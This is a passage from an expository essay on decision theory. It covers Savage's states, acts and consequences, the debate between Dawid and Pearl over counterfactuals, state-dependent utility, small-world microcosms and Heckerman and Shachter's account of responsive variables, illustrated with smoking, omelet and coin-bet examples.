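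The advantage of l(s) over l is that l(s) doesn't depend on what she chooses, so she can learn something about it before choosing. A test might show how susceptible her lungs are to smoke. No such test could be worth more to her than knowing l(s) outright, so she should never pay more than that for one.

Suppose her chance of cancer is 20% if she continues and 5% if she quits, and that smoking adds 1 to her utility while cancer subtracts 10. Continuing has an expected utility of −1 and quitting −0.5, so without further information she should quit. But those two percentages don't determine the probabilities of the four states. Here are the two extremes that fit them:

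| State | If state 4 is impossible | If state 3 is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cancer only if she continues) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 (no cancer either way) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 (cancer either way) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (cancer only if she quits) | 0 | 0.05 |

If she knew the state, she would quit in state 1 and smoke in the others, including state 3, where quitting wouldn't save her. If she could learn the state before choosing, her expected utility would be 0.35 with the first set of probabilities and 0.80 with the second. Knowing the state would therefore raise her expected utility by 0.85 in the first case and 1.30 in the second, although her choice without that knowledge is the same in both.

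Mapping variables also require more judgments. The smoker needs two probabilities, one for cancer under each act, but three to assign probabilities to the four states. With three acts and six consequences, the numbers rise to 15 and 215. Heckerman and Shachter expect reasonable assumptions of independence to reduce the work, and they refer to Howard's method for assessing these confusing probabilities.

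### Dawid's objection

Even an ideal trial, with thousands of smokers assigned at random to continue or quit, would not show which column of probabilities is right. It would show the 20% and the 5%, but not the probability that the same smoker would get cancer under both acts. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the British statistician Philip Dawid (2000) argued for avoiding such quantities because we can never observe them or test our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He proposed using ordinary Bayesian decision analysis instead, which requires only the probability of cancer under each act.

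Dawid accepts the question of what would happen if she smoked. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he distinguishes hypotheticals from counterfactuals and complains that people often say "counterfactual" when they mean "hypothetical". Before she decides, "Will I get cancer if I continue?" is a hypothetical, which calls for a forecast that she could check by continuing. Once she has quit, "Would I have got cancer if I had continued?" is a counterfactual. To choose, she needs one hypothetical for each act. A state in the smoking table combines the two answers into a joint claim that no observation can check.

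Dawid is right about the choice itself. The expected utilities of continuing and quitting depend only on the two percentages, so every set of state probabilities that fits them leads to the same choice. The value of information is a weaker defense of the joint probabilities than it seems. The smoker could ignore the upper limit and value an actual test directly, by estimating how likely cancer would be under each act given each possible test result. This requires only probabilities that data could inform.

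It is harder to do without counterfactuals once the result is known. Dawid himself contrasted the question of whether aspirin will help my headache with the question of whether my headache went away because I took it. *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, a reply published the same year by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2000), challenged him to express the second question without counterfactuals. The smoking example raises similar questions. Somebody who smoked and got cancer is in state 1 or state 3, and smoking made the difference only in state 1. The probability that it did is 0.15/0.20, or 75%, with the first set of probabilities, and 100% with the second. If state 4 is ruled out, the probability must be 75%. Pearl calls this kind of assumption monotonicity and points out that comparing experimental with nonexperimental data can refute it.

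Pearl also thought that we could test answers to the second question. If aspirin has cured a person's headache once, it should be more likely than average to help with their next one, and we can follow people through many headaches to check. This assumes that people don't change much between headaches. It is a good answer for aspirin but not for lung cancer, because nobody can go back and try the other act.

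Dawid had called these models "fatalistic" because they seem to imply that each patient's reaction to a treatment is predetermined. Pearl replied by letting u stand for everything that might affect the reaction, including whatever happens after the treatment. For any u, a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no response can be related in only four ways: the response never occurs, always occurs, occurs only with the treatment, or occurs only without it. These are the four rows of the smoking table, and each row covers many values of u, as it did with the susceptibility of lung tissue.

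Pearl's reply assumes that u leaves nothing to chance, and he thought that only quantum phenomena might conflict with this. If some chance did remain, there might be no fact about what would have happened to a woman who quit, and her state would be missing an entry. Savage makes the same assumption when he requires the act and the state to determine the consequence. If somebody tosses a coin whatever she does, the state can simply include the result. But if somebody tosses it only when she chooses a particular act, the state has to include how the coin would have landed even when she chooses another act and nobody tosses it.

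Users of potential outcomes have since conceded part of Dawid's case. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with him that the joint distribution of the potential outcomes is metaphysical, but not that each outcome's own distribution is. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcomed a later version of Dawid's theory that includes a variable for the treatment a patient would have received without intervention. They restated it in a form equivalent to their own diagrams, which show potential outcomes under one intervention at a time. Dawid's reply, *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024), sets out where the two approaches still differ. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, keeps counterfactuals but removes assumptions from Pearl's account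 that he too considers unwarranted. The revised account also applies to models in which causes only change the probability of their effects.

### Caring about what would have happened

So far the smoker has cared only about what actually happens to her. A doctor may also care about what would have happened under the other treatment. She may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug, when he would have survived on the standard treatment, than to lose a patient on the standard treatment whom the drug would have saved. Her utility then depends on both potential outcomes, and their joint probabilities, which no trial can reveal, affect which treatment she should choose. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) develops a theory for such cases. Dawid objected to this kind of approach, as he had to the older models. His *Personalised Decision-Making without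 Counterfactuals* (2023), a response to related proposals by Pearl and others, calls their approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided".

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counterfactual utility against several recent critics. Two of these critics, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, used a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose a player gets a utility of 1 for choosing the first gun when it spares him and the second would have killed him, 1/2 for choosing the second gun when it spares him and the first would have killed him, and 0 otherwise. If the two outcomes are independent, the first gun has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42. By this measure he should pick the more dangerous gun,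 which is ridiculous.

Koch and colleagues answer that the utilities are ridiculous for roulette but might suit a judge. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released without conditions, and 6/7 would if the judge imposed cash bail. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm bail does than to the rearrests it prevents. This reply is fair, but her decision still depends on assuming that the potential outcomes are independent. If everyone who would avoid rearrest after release would also avoid it under bail, release scores 0, bail scores half of 1/42, and her decision is reversed. She could not learn from any record of past cases which assumption is right. She would need neither assumption if her utility were a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how the outcomes are linked. Koch and colleagues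 report that these additive utilities are the largest class whose expected values can be determined from data.

Another complaint, from Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud, is that such preferences can go round in a circle. Consider three equally likely states and a person who cares only whether her act does better than the one she turned down:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $1 | $2 | $3 |
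| g | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| h | $2 | $3 | $1 |

She prefers f to g because it does better in two states out of three. For the same reason she prefers g to h, and h to f, which violates Savage's P1. Koch and colleagues accept that this can happen if we rank acts by their actual outcomes. They avoid it by ranking whole lists of potential outcomes together with the act chosen, so that getting $2 and missing $1 differs from getting $2 and missing $3. This requires the person to rank policies that depend on all the potential outcomes at once. Nobody could carry out such a policy, because nobody can observe all those outcomes.

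### Doing without given states

The reverse procedure still requires a list of consequences, and many decisions don't come with one. Someone choosing between buying IBM shares and leaving the money in the bank is given neither states nor consequences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, say that for many decisions it is "ridiculous" to assume a natural set of states that the person could describe. They consider Savage closer to their view than his successors, who came to treat the states as given. In a 2018 version of the paper, they note that Savage's decision-maker constructs the states while thinking about the problem, and that his discussion of the rotten egg foreshadows this.

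One response is to drop states altogether. Blume and colleagues report that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 2004, and Edi Karni in 2006, raised similar objections and developed theories that attach probabilities directly to outcomes. The smoker would start with her probabilities of 20% and 5% and would not need to ask which row of the table she is in.

Blume and colleagues instead derive the states from a person's preferences. She chooses among simple programs, such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". The conditions in these programs, called tests, are sentences in her own language. If her preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility such that she prefers the program with the higher expected utility. The states, like the probabilities, are subjective.

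Their main axiom concerns two equally long lists of programs. Whatever the test results, the two lists lead to the same actions, each the same number of times. The decision maker may not then find every program in the first list at least as good as the program in the same position in the second, and one of them strictly better. This rules out circular preferences, for example. The lists a, b, c and b, c, a contain the same programs, so if she finds a at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, she can't strictly prefer c to a.

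Because the tests are sentences, the theory can accommodate people who respond to wording. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the postoperative period and 34 are alive after five years, while with radiation the figures are 100 and 22. Others read the same facts as numbers of deaths. Blume and colleagues report that 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. In Savage's framework "90 live" and "10 die" are the same event, so the wording shouldn't matter. But a person who hasn't connected the two sentences may have states in which one is true and the other false. Blume and colleagues also allow states that break the laws of logic, which would cover somebody who is unsure of a digit of π.

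This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Blume and colleagues cite a result by Konrad Grabiszewski that almost any orderly set of preferences fits expected utility for some choice of states. On their reading, people who seem irrational in an experiment may only be dividing up the world differently from the experimenter. But if we can choose the states after seeing the preferences, expected utility rules out very little unless we have some independent idea of what the person's states are.

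Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, tie acts to the decision maker's language as well. Their acts have the form "make this sentence true", where the sentence might be "the minimum wage is $15". The sentence leaves open what else would change, such as whether businesses would close or replace workers with machines. The theory assumes that the act leads to whichever state, among those where the sentence is true, the decision maker considers closest to the present one. It also derives her idea of closeness from her preferences. Two policymakers can therefore agree on what the act is but treat it as different functions from states to consequences.

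## Consequences, and how much of the world a model takes in

Savage suggested that consequences could also be called "states of the person", as opposed to states of the world, or, stretching an economist's term, the person's possible incomes. Both names fit the theory, since only consequences have utilities in it. A rotten egg, for example, matters to the cook only through its effect on his breakfast.

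This works only if each consequence is worth the same in every state, as P3 requires. Owning a bathing suit fails this test, since a person who preferred it to a tennis racket would change her mind on learning that her picnic would be nowhere near water. Savage answers that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the consequences are the experiences they lead to. Learning the picnic's location changes which of these experiences she can have, but not which she prefers.

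Inferring a person's probabilities from her choices also depends on this requirement. Her choice between two bets with the same prize shows which event she thinks more probable only if the prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs.

### Aumann's letter

The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this requirement in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 book. Aumann imagined a man who loves his wife so much that life without her would hardly be worth living. She needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 either on her survival or on a fair coin landing heads. He may well bet on her survival, since winning money would do him little good if she died. By Savage's definition, her survival is then more probable for him than heads, although he thinks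 the two are equally likely.

The error can be large. Suppose he gives her a 50% chance of surviving, and winning $100 adds 10 to his utility if she lives and 1 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is then worth ½ × 10 = 5 to him. A lottery that pays $100 with probability r, whether or not she lives, is worth r × (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 5.5r. The two are equal when r is 10/11, so someone inferring his probability from his bets would put it at about 91% instead of 50%.

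If money were worthless to him after his wife's death, he would violate P3, because he would prefer $100 to nothing in general but not given her death. But if any sum is worth a tenth as much to him when she is dead, he violates none of the seven postulates, and one cannot detect the mistake from his choices.

Savage replied that he had been vaguely aware of such difficulties for some time and thought them serious, but was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He also applied the remedy from the picnic example by including what happens to the wife in the husband's consequences, so that $100 with her alive and $100 with her dead are different consequences. But the theory then requires a constant act that gives him a living wife even in the state where the operation kills her. Savage said he could contemplate such an act, in which she medically dies and yet returns to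 her husband in good health.

Most people will find that at least as hard to imagine as a six-egg omelet with a rotten egg in it. Savage avoided the problem in his own bet on the brown and white eggs by including a promise to replace both eggs, but nobody can make the husband a similar promise.

### The same choices with other probabilities

The trouble is not confined to people with sick wives. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, starts from the fact that a person's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. We can therefore change the probabilities as we like if we change the utilities to compensate. Here are the cook's earlier utilities with an even chance of a good egg, next to a second set with an 80% chance:

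| Act | Good (0.5) | Rotten (0.5) | Good (0.8) | Rotten (0.2) | Expected utility in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 5.625 | 17.5 | 8 |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 3.75 | 20 | 7 |

The second cook is much more confident that the egg is good, but any difference between two breakfasts matters four times as much to him when it is rotten. The two cooks would rank these acts, and all 36 functions from states to consequences, in the same order. Savage's theorem assigns both cooks a probability of 0.5 that the egg is good. That is the only probability that fits their preferences if utility doesn't vary with the state, but we can't tell from their preferences whether it does.

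Baccelli points out that one could even assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies the postulates and attribute all the differences in their behavior to their utilities. A person who seems to regard an event as impossible might think it quite likely but not care what she gets if it happens. P3 and P4 rule out some ways utility might depend on the state, but they still allow it to be rescaled from state to state, and Baccelli holds that no stricter version of them could prevent this. What a person wants is easier to recover than what she believes, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the consequences within a state or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, except in states she treats as impossible.

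None of this changes what the cooks should do, since both should use the saucer. But it matters to anyone who wants to use a person's choices to measure her beliefs, as Savage did.

### How fully to describe a consequence

The remedy for the picnic was to describe the consequences more fully. Thoma reports that the philosopher James Joyce turned this into a rule in 1999. The description of an outcome is incomplete if adding any circumstance would make a person like the outcome more. By this rule, Thoma's own table about living on a boat is "hopelessly underspecified". It distinguishes a year with storm damage from a year without, but she also cares exactly how much money she will have. Each outcome has to be split into many, and the states have to be split to match.

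Tables like that soon become too large to use. Fuller descriptions can also mean that the theory rules out very little. Suppose somebody prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. P1 rules out this circle. But if she counts "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" as different outcomes, she has four outcomes in a consistent order. The philosopher John Broome proposes adding rules about which differences a rational person may care about. If it is irrational to care what the alternative was, the two versions of a must rank equally, and her preferences are circular again. Such rules have to come from outside Savage's theory, which allows a consequence to include anything that concerns the person.

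### Jones and the car

A complete description of a consequence would cover the rest of the person's life. Savage thought a single lifelong choice ridiculous in practice, and he called its states and consequences the grand world. People divide the grand world into small worlds and treat each as if it were complete. Earlier in the book, Savage had said that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world and that the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. In section 5.5 he tried to improve on that answer.

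Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Buying the convertible is a gamble, although the obvious analysis treats all three options as sure things. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and whether it is worth having depends on whether Jones manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. He would regret buying either car if somebody in his family fell ill and he needed the cash. If prices were about to rise sharply, he would be glad to have exchanged his dollars for almost anything durable. Savage concluded that a consequence is an idealization "that can perhaps never be well approximated".

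Savage therefore defined the parts of a small world in terms of the grand one. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. For example, if the small world is one brown egg and the larger world is the whole dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is one state of the small world but covers 2^11 = 2,048 states of the larger one, since each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. The small world includes all 2,048 states but does not distinguish among them.

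A small-world consequence is a grand-world *act*. "Getting the convertible" assigns a grand-world consequence to every grand-world state, such as a happy summer if the vacation goes ahead, or a car its owner has to sell if his daughter falls ill. Its utility in the small world should be its expected utility in the grand world.

Savage then offers Jones a choice of lottery tickets to introduce uncertainty that Jones would recognize as such. Each ticket will win him the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. A state of this small world specifies the prize on each ticket, so three tickets would give 4³ = 64 states. Heckerman and Shachter later built the smoker's states the same way.

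Savage anticipated the complaint that a prize isn't an act, because winning a thousand dollars only lets Jones choose among many ways of spending it. He agreed that this description was more accurate, but thought that, at least in a first attempt, the best of those choices could stand for the prize.

### A small world with the wrong probabilities

Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies the seven postulates. A pseudo-microcosm is also a *microcosm* if its probability for each event equals the event's probability in the grand world, and its utility for each consequence equals that consequence's expected utility in the grand world.

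P1 and P2 hold in any small world because they hold in the grand one. P7 holds because Savage allows a small world only a finite number of consequences. Only P3 to P6 need checking, and he thought one could usually satisfy them by enlarging the small world a little, for instance by adding a coin. He then proved, to his own surprise, that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm are always right, though he gave an example in which the probabilities are wrong.

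Let the grand-world states be the points of a square whose sides have length 1. Each point has a horizontal coordinate x and a vertical coordinate y, and the probability that the true state lies in some region is the region's area. The small world ignores y, so its states are vertical lines, one for each value of x. Its consequences are nothing, which has a utility of 0 at every point, a prize h, and some multiples of h. Savage lets h be any positive function. Suppose that h(x, y) = 2x, so that the prize is worth almost nothing near the left edge of the square and almost 2 near the right edge. (It is worth exactly 0 on the left edge itself, but a line has no area, so this makes no difference.)

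The expected utility of having the prize h for certain is the integral of 2x from 0 to 1, which is 1, and this is its utility in the small world. A bet that pays h if the point is in the left half of the square has an expected utility equal to the integral of 2x from 0 to ½, which is ¼. Somebody who sees only the small world concludes that the left half has a probability of ¼, because the bet has a quarter of the prize's utility. But the left half is half of the square, so its probability in the grand world is ½.

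In general, the event "x is less than a" has probability a² in the small world instead of a. The small world can also rank two events in the wrong order. The strip between x = ½ and x = ¾ has a small-world probability of 9/16 − 1/4 = 5/16, which is higher than the left half's 1/4, although the strip has only half the area.

The person's preferences satisfy the postulates despite all this. Doubling the prize doubles the value of every bet, so changing the stakes never changes which event she bets on, and P4 holds. She prefers two prizes to one given any event with positive probability, as P3 requires. She can also cut the square into strips as thin as she likes, which satisfies P6.

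The error arises because the small world treats the prize as a single consequence with a utility of 1, when its average worth is ½ in the left half of the square and 1½ in the right half. The person is reluctant to bet on the left half because there is less to win there. The small world cannot represent a prize whose value varies with x, so her reluctance looks like doubt that the point is on the left.

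The husband's bet on his wife's operation goes wrong in the same way, and Savage's formula covers both cases. When the alternative to winning a prize is getting nothing, the small-world probability of an event is its true probability, multiplied by the average value of the prize given that event and divided by the average value of the prize overall. This gives ½ × ½ ÷ 1 = ¼ for the left half of the square and ½ × 10 ÷ 5.5 = 10/11 for the wife's survival.

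As long as every bet pays in multiples of h, the person still ranks her acts correctly. A bet of h on the left half is worth ¼ × 1 in the small world and ½ × ½ in the grand world, and both equal ¼. The mistake matters only when she uses the probability of ¼ for something else. If she is offered a new prize that is worth 1 at every point, she will value a bet that pays this prize on the left half at ¼, when it is really worth ½. Adding the new prize to the model would reveal the mistake, because she would prefer the new prize to h given the left half and h to the new prize given the right half, which violates P3.

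### Savage's missing test

Savage gave an exact condition for a pseudo-microcosm to be a microcosm. For any two small-world consequences, such as the sedan and the convertible, the amount by which one is better than the other must have the same average given every small-world event of positive probability. In a pseudo-microcosm, checking one pair of consequences with different utilities is enough. The difference between h and nothing averages ½ in the left half of the square and 1½ in the right, so it fails the condition.

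To use this test on a real decision, Jones would need to know how the value of a convertible varies over all the states of the grand world, and the small world was supposed to make that unnecessary. Savage complained that the condition seems impossible to verify "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two consequences would pass automatically if each had the same value in every grand-world state, but the story of Jones had cast doubt on whether any such consequences exist. Savage writes that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced this last point into his "reluctant mind".

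Savage did think some cases were safe. If an official draws numbered tickets from a drum, the number that comes up affects an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery. A car is worth the same to Jones whether the number is 12 or 57, so his bets on the numbers show how likely he thinks each one is. Savage was sure of this but could not explain why formally. He considered the danger of being deceived by a pseudo-microcosm "remote", though he admitted that the lack of a workable criterion was "ground for caution".

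The word "remote" seems too optimistic. If a ticket wins Jones the convertible only if he gets his long vacation, he will value it highly because he would enjoy the car most then. Someone who judged his confidence in the vacation by what he would pay for the ticket would overestimate it. Insurance has the same feature, since it pays out when the buyer's circumstances have changed. A thousand dollars may mean much more to a family whose house has just burned down, so the price they would pay for fire insurance is a poor guide to how likely they think a fire is.

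### Does a small world have to match the grand one?

Joyce answered that a person is rational in using a small world to the extent that she is justified in believing it will give the same solution as the grand world. She doesn't have to solve the larger problem, which no one can do, but she needs some reason to think that the details she left out wouldn't change her choice. Joyce argued that Jeffrey's decision theory generally allows this and Savage's doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, the outcome of an act specifies both the act and the state, so its value can differ from one state to another. Dividing the states more finely or more coarsely doesn't change an act's expected utility, provided the person evaluates the coarse outcomes correctly.

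In the square example, someone following Jeffrey can divide the square into left and right halves and give each its true probability of ½. "Having the prize when the point is on the left" is one outcome, with a value of ½, and "having the prize when the point is on the right" is another, with a value of 1½. A bet on the left half is then worth ½ × ½ = ¼, so both the value and the probabilities are correct. This removes the mistake for a person who already knows her probabilities. It doesn't show how to infer them from her choices, because Jeffrey's representation theorem usually allows more than one set of probabilities.

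Thoma thinks Joyce's condition may be too strict for a theory meant to guide action. Thinking takes effort, and a person might reasonably use a small world even if she is fairly sure that the grand world would give a different answer, as long as the two answers are close enough. Jones might lose a little by ignoring inflation, but less than he would lose by spending a month on forecasts. This is sensible advice, but Savage's theory as it stands can't justify it, because the theory treats thinking as effortless.

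A more radical response is to give up the idea that there is a grand-world answer to match. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that people construct their probabilities, preferences and small worlds while thinking about a problem. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the person's situation with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. In some cases a different kind of argument is more convincing. Shafer also held that Savage could not set aside the evidence that people violate his postulates, because his case for the postulates relied on assumptions about people that experiments had refuted.

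Shafer thinks the drum is a good small world because Jones's position really is like a gambler's, and the vacation ticket is a poor one because the comparison doesn't hold there. This view fits Savage's examples well and explains why his confidence about the drum was so hard to formalize, but it gives up much of what he wanted. If an analysis is only an analogy, someone who rejects its advice may find the analogy weak, and Savage's postulates can't show that she is inconsistent.

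Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, criticizes Savage's successors. He compares economists who apply the theory to every decision with people who use Euclid's geometry on the surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle drawn on the ground add up to 180 degrees, as near as anyone can measure, but those of a very large one add up to much more. Binmore thinks that Savage's theory similarly holds only in small worlds. Before the postulates apply, a person must have considered everything she might learn, asked herself what she would then believe, and adjusted her opinions until they fit together, and a world is small if she can finish doing this.

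In a larger world, something may happen whose implications the decision-maker never worked out. Binmore's example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Suppose such a surprise reverses her view of which of two events is more likely, even though nothing in her earlier opinions called for the change. The reversal would be irrational if she had already thought everything through, but if she hadn't, she would be foolish not to think again. Binmore adds that nobody would blame Newton for failing to explore what happens near the speed of light.

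Binmore cites Savage's ridicule of lifelong planning as evidence that Savage meant the theory for small worlds only. Binmore is right about how Savage expected people to use the theory. But in section 5.5 Savage also assumes that the person has probabilities and utilities in the grand world, and he judges each small world by whether it agrees with them. If the theory did not apply to the grand world, the left half of the square would have no true probability of ½, and a small world that gave it ¼ would not be wrong.

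Some economists and philosophers neither hold to Savage's standard nor propose a replacement for it. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* describes the Bayesian approach as an elegant but imperfect way of representing uncertainty, to be used alongside others depending on the application. It also calls for an account of rational belief that can distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. Savage's postulates can't make this distinction, because they require only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. The cook can satisfy all of them and still be 99 percent sure, for no reason, that the sixth egg is good.

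## What is controlled directly and what only through the choice

The cook directly controls his act, such as throwing the sixth egg away. He has no control over the state, which is whether the egg is rotten. He can affect the consequence, such as whether he gets a six-egg omelet, only through his choice of act.

Savage's definitions imply a distinction between what a person controls directly and what she controls only through her choices. Heckerman and Shachter built their theory of cause on this distinction and worded it differently in each of three papers. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, from 1994, a person picks the value of a *decision variable*, such as whether to smoke. Whether she gets lung cancer is a *chance variable*, which is "at most indirectly affected by the decision maker's choices". In a 1995 conference paper, they wrote that we control acts directly and consequences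 "only indirectly through choosing". In a journal article that same year, they wrote that we can choose acts but not consequences.

The journal wording is the bluntest and leaves out that choosing an act affects what happens. The conference wording includes this but suggests that the person has some control over everything that happens to her, even though she has none over rain on her picnic. The 1994 version is the most accurate because the words "at most" cover both the omelet and the rain.

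### Variables that respond to the choice

Heckerman and Shachter describe the consequences in the omelet story with three chance variables: the number of eggs in the omelet, the number of good eggs wasted, and whether there is a saucer to wash.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 in omelet; 0 wasted; no saucer | 0 in omelet; 5 wasted; no saucer |
| Break into saucer | 6 in omelet; 0 wasted; saucer | 5 in omelet; 0 wasted; saucer |
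| Throw away | 5 in omelet; 1 wasted; no saucer | 5 in omelet; 0 wasted; no saucer |

They split acts into decision variables in the same way. Someone who chooses a shirt, trousers and shoes for work, with two options for each, has three decision variables and eight acts. The cook has one decision variable with three values.

Control can be defined exactly using the notation X[S, D], which stands for the value of a variable X when the state is S and the person chooses act D. If o is the number of eggs in the omelet, then o[good, throw away] = 5. A chance variable X is *responsive* to the decision if there is a possible state S and a pair of acts D₁ and D₂ for which X[S, D₁] ≠ X[S, D₂]. Otherwise, X is *unresponsive*. In the table, X is responsive if at least one column contains two different values of X.

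All three omelet variables are responsive to the cook's choice. If the egg is good, using the bowl gives a six-egg omelet and wastes no good eggs, while throwing the egg away gives a five-egg omelet and wastes one. The saucer needs washing only if he uses it. The comparison has to stay within one column, because differences between columns for the same act come from the egg and not from his choice. For example, using the saucer gives a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten.

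Indirect control can be complete. Once the cook has chosen his act, he knows whether there will be a saucer to wash, because that is the same whether the egg is good or rotten. Whether there is a saucer to wash is still a chance variable, since he determines it only through his choice of where to break the egg.

The condition of the egg is unresponsive. Heckerman and Shachter allow the state to be a chance variable, and it is then unresponsive by definition, because the state is the same throughout a column.

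Whether a variable is responsive also depends on which acts are available. If the cook had no saucer and could only use the bowl or throw the egg away, there would be no saucer to wash either way, so that variable would be unresponsive. It depends on the person's beliefs as well, because only states she considers possible count. Someone might think that a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself has no effect on cancer. She would give zero probability to the two states in which her choice makes a difference, so for her, cancer would be unresponsive to smoking. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter called both her and a person with the usual view "correct", as long as each decides in line with her own beliefs. That word is too generous, because one of them is wrong about smoking, even if both may be consistent.

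### Why she can't look first

Nobody can observe a responsive variable before the person chooses. Suppose somebody tells the cook, before he has touched the sixth egg, that his omelet will have six eggs. He can make this false by throwing the egg away. If the egg is good, two of his acts would give a six-egg omelet and the third a five-egg omelet, so there is no single number to observe until he chooses.

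Decision analysts sometimes imagine a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future with certainty, and they consider a variable well defined if she could tell its value. Heckerman and Shachter point out that even she can know the future only conditional on decisions people have yet to make. She could tell the cook that the egg is good, or that he would get six eggs if he used the bowl. Both statements are about the state, which doesn't depend on his choice.

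If the smoker is in the state in which she gets cancer whatever she does, a clairvoyant could truthfully warn her of it before she chooses. If smoking would make the difference, the clairvoyant would have to wait for her choice. The warning may make the smoker seem to be an exception, but it is not possible in every state, so it reveals which state she is in.

For this to work, each variable must refer to a particular time. The number of eggs in the omelet means the number after the cook has acted. The number in the bowl beforehand is five whatever he does, and he can see it. Heckerman and Shachter treat these as separate variables, only the first of which is responsive to the cook's choice.

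### A bet on a fair coin

A choice can affect something without changing its probability. For example, somebody bets on heads or tails, and a person who doesn't know her bet then tosses a fair coin. Her probability of winning is one half whichever side she picks, but whether she wins depends on her bet as well as on the toss.

| Bet | The coin lands heads | The coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | win | lose |
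| Tails | lose | win |

Winning is responsive to the bet, since each column contains both a win and a loss. But her probability of winning is 1/2 whichever way she bets. Switching from heads to tails turns a loss into a win if the coin lands tails and a win into a loss if it lands heads. These outcomes are equally likely, so the changes cancel. If the coin landed heads with probability p, she would win with probability p by betting on heads and 1 − p by betting on tails. These probabilities are equal only when p is 1/2, whereas winning is responsive for any p.

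Conversely, Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a variable X is unresponsive to a decision, it is also probabilistically independent of it. An unresponsive variable has the same value in a given state whichever act the decision maker chooses, so the state alone determines X. The probability that X has a certain value is the total probability of the states in which it has that value, and this total is the same for every act. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the states don't vary with the act.

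It follows that if two acts give a variable different probabilities, the variable must be responsive. The smoker's chance of cancer was 20% if she continued and 5% if she quit, so there has to be a possible state in which her choice matters. But equal probabilities would not prove that it doesn't. Suppose a large trial found cancer in 20% of the people who continued and 20% of those who quit. Here are two explanations:

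| State | Smoking has no effect | Effects cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only if she continues | 0 | 0.1 |
| No cancer either way | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cancer either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cancer only if she quits | 0 | 0.1 |

In the last column, the choice determines whether cancer occurs in one out of five smokers, but it harms as many people as it protects. The trial could not distinguish between the two explanations, which is the problem Dawid complained about.

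A bettor who has to choose now has no reason to prefer heads to tails, but responsiveness matters if she could learn something first. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing 0. Her expected utility is 1/2 with either bet, but it would be 1 if she could see how the coin lands before betting. Now suppose the other person ignores her bet and gives her the prize whenever the coin lands heads. Her chance of winning is still 1/2 with either bet, but seeing the coin first wouldn't help her, because winning no longer responds to her bet.

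### The doctor, the patient and the cure

A choice often affects one thing through another. Heckerman and Shachter describe a physician who recommends for or against a treatment. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and he is cured or isn't. The physician's recommendation is the only decision variable. Whether the patient takes the treatment is a chance variable, because she can only advise him.

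Each recommendation has four possible results, because the patient may or may not take the treatment and may or may not recover. With two recommendations, that makes 4² = 16 states. The rows below sort the states by how the patient reacts to advice, and the columns sort them by under what conditions he recovers.

| Patient | Cured either way | Cured only if she recommends it | Cured only if she advises against it | Cured neither way |
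|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier: takes it only if she recommends it | always cured | helped by treatment | hurt by treatment | never cured |
| Defier: takes it only if she advises against it | always cured | hurt by treatment | helped by treatment | never cured |
| Always taker | cured | ruled out | ruled out | not cured |
| Never taker | cured | ruled out | ruled out | not cured |

In each of the four states marked "ruled out", the patient makes the same choice about the treatment whatever the physician says, yet what she says changes whether he is cured. Heckerman and Shachter suppose that the physician believes this is impossible, which leaves twelve states.

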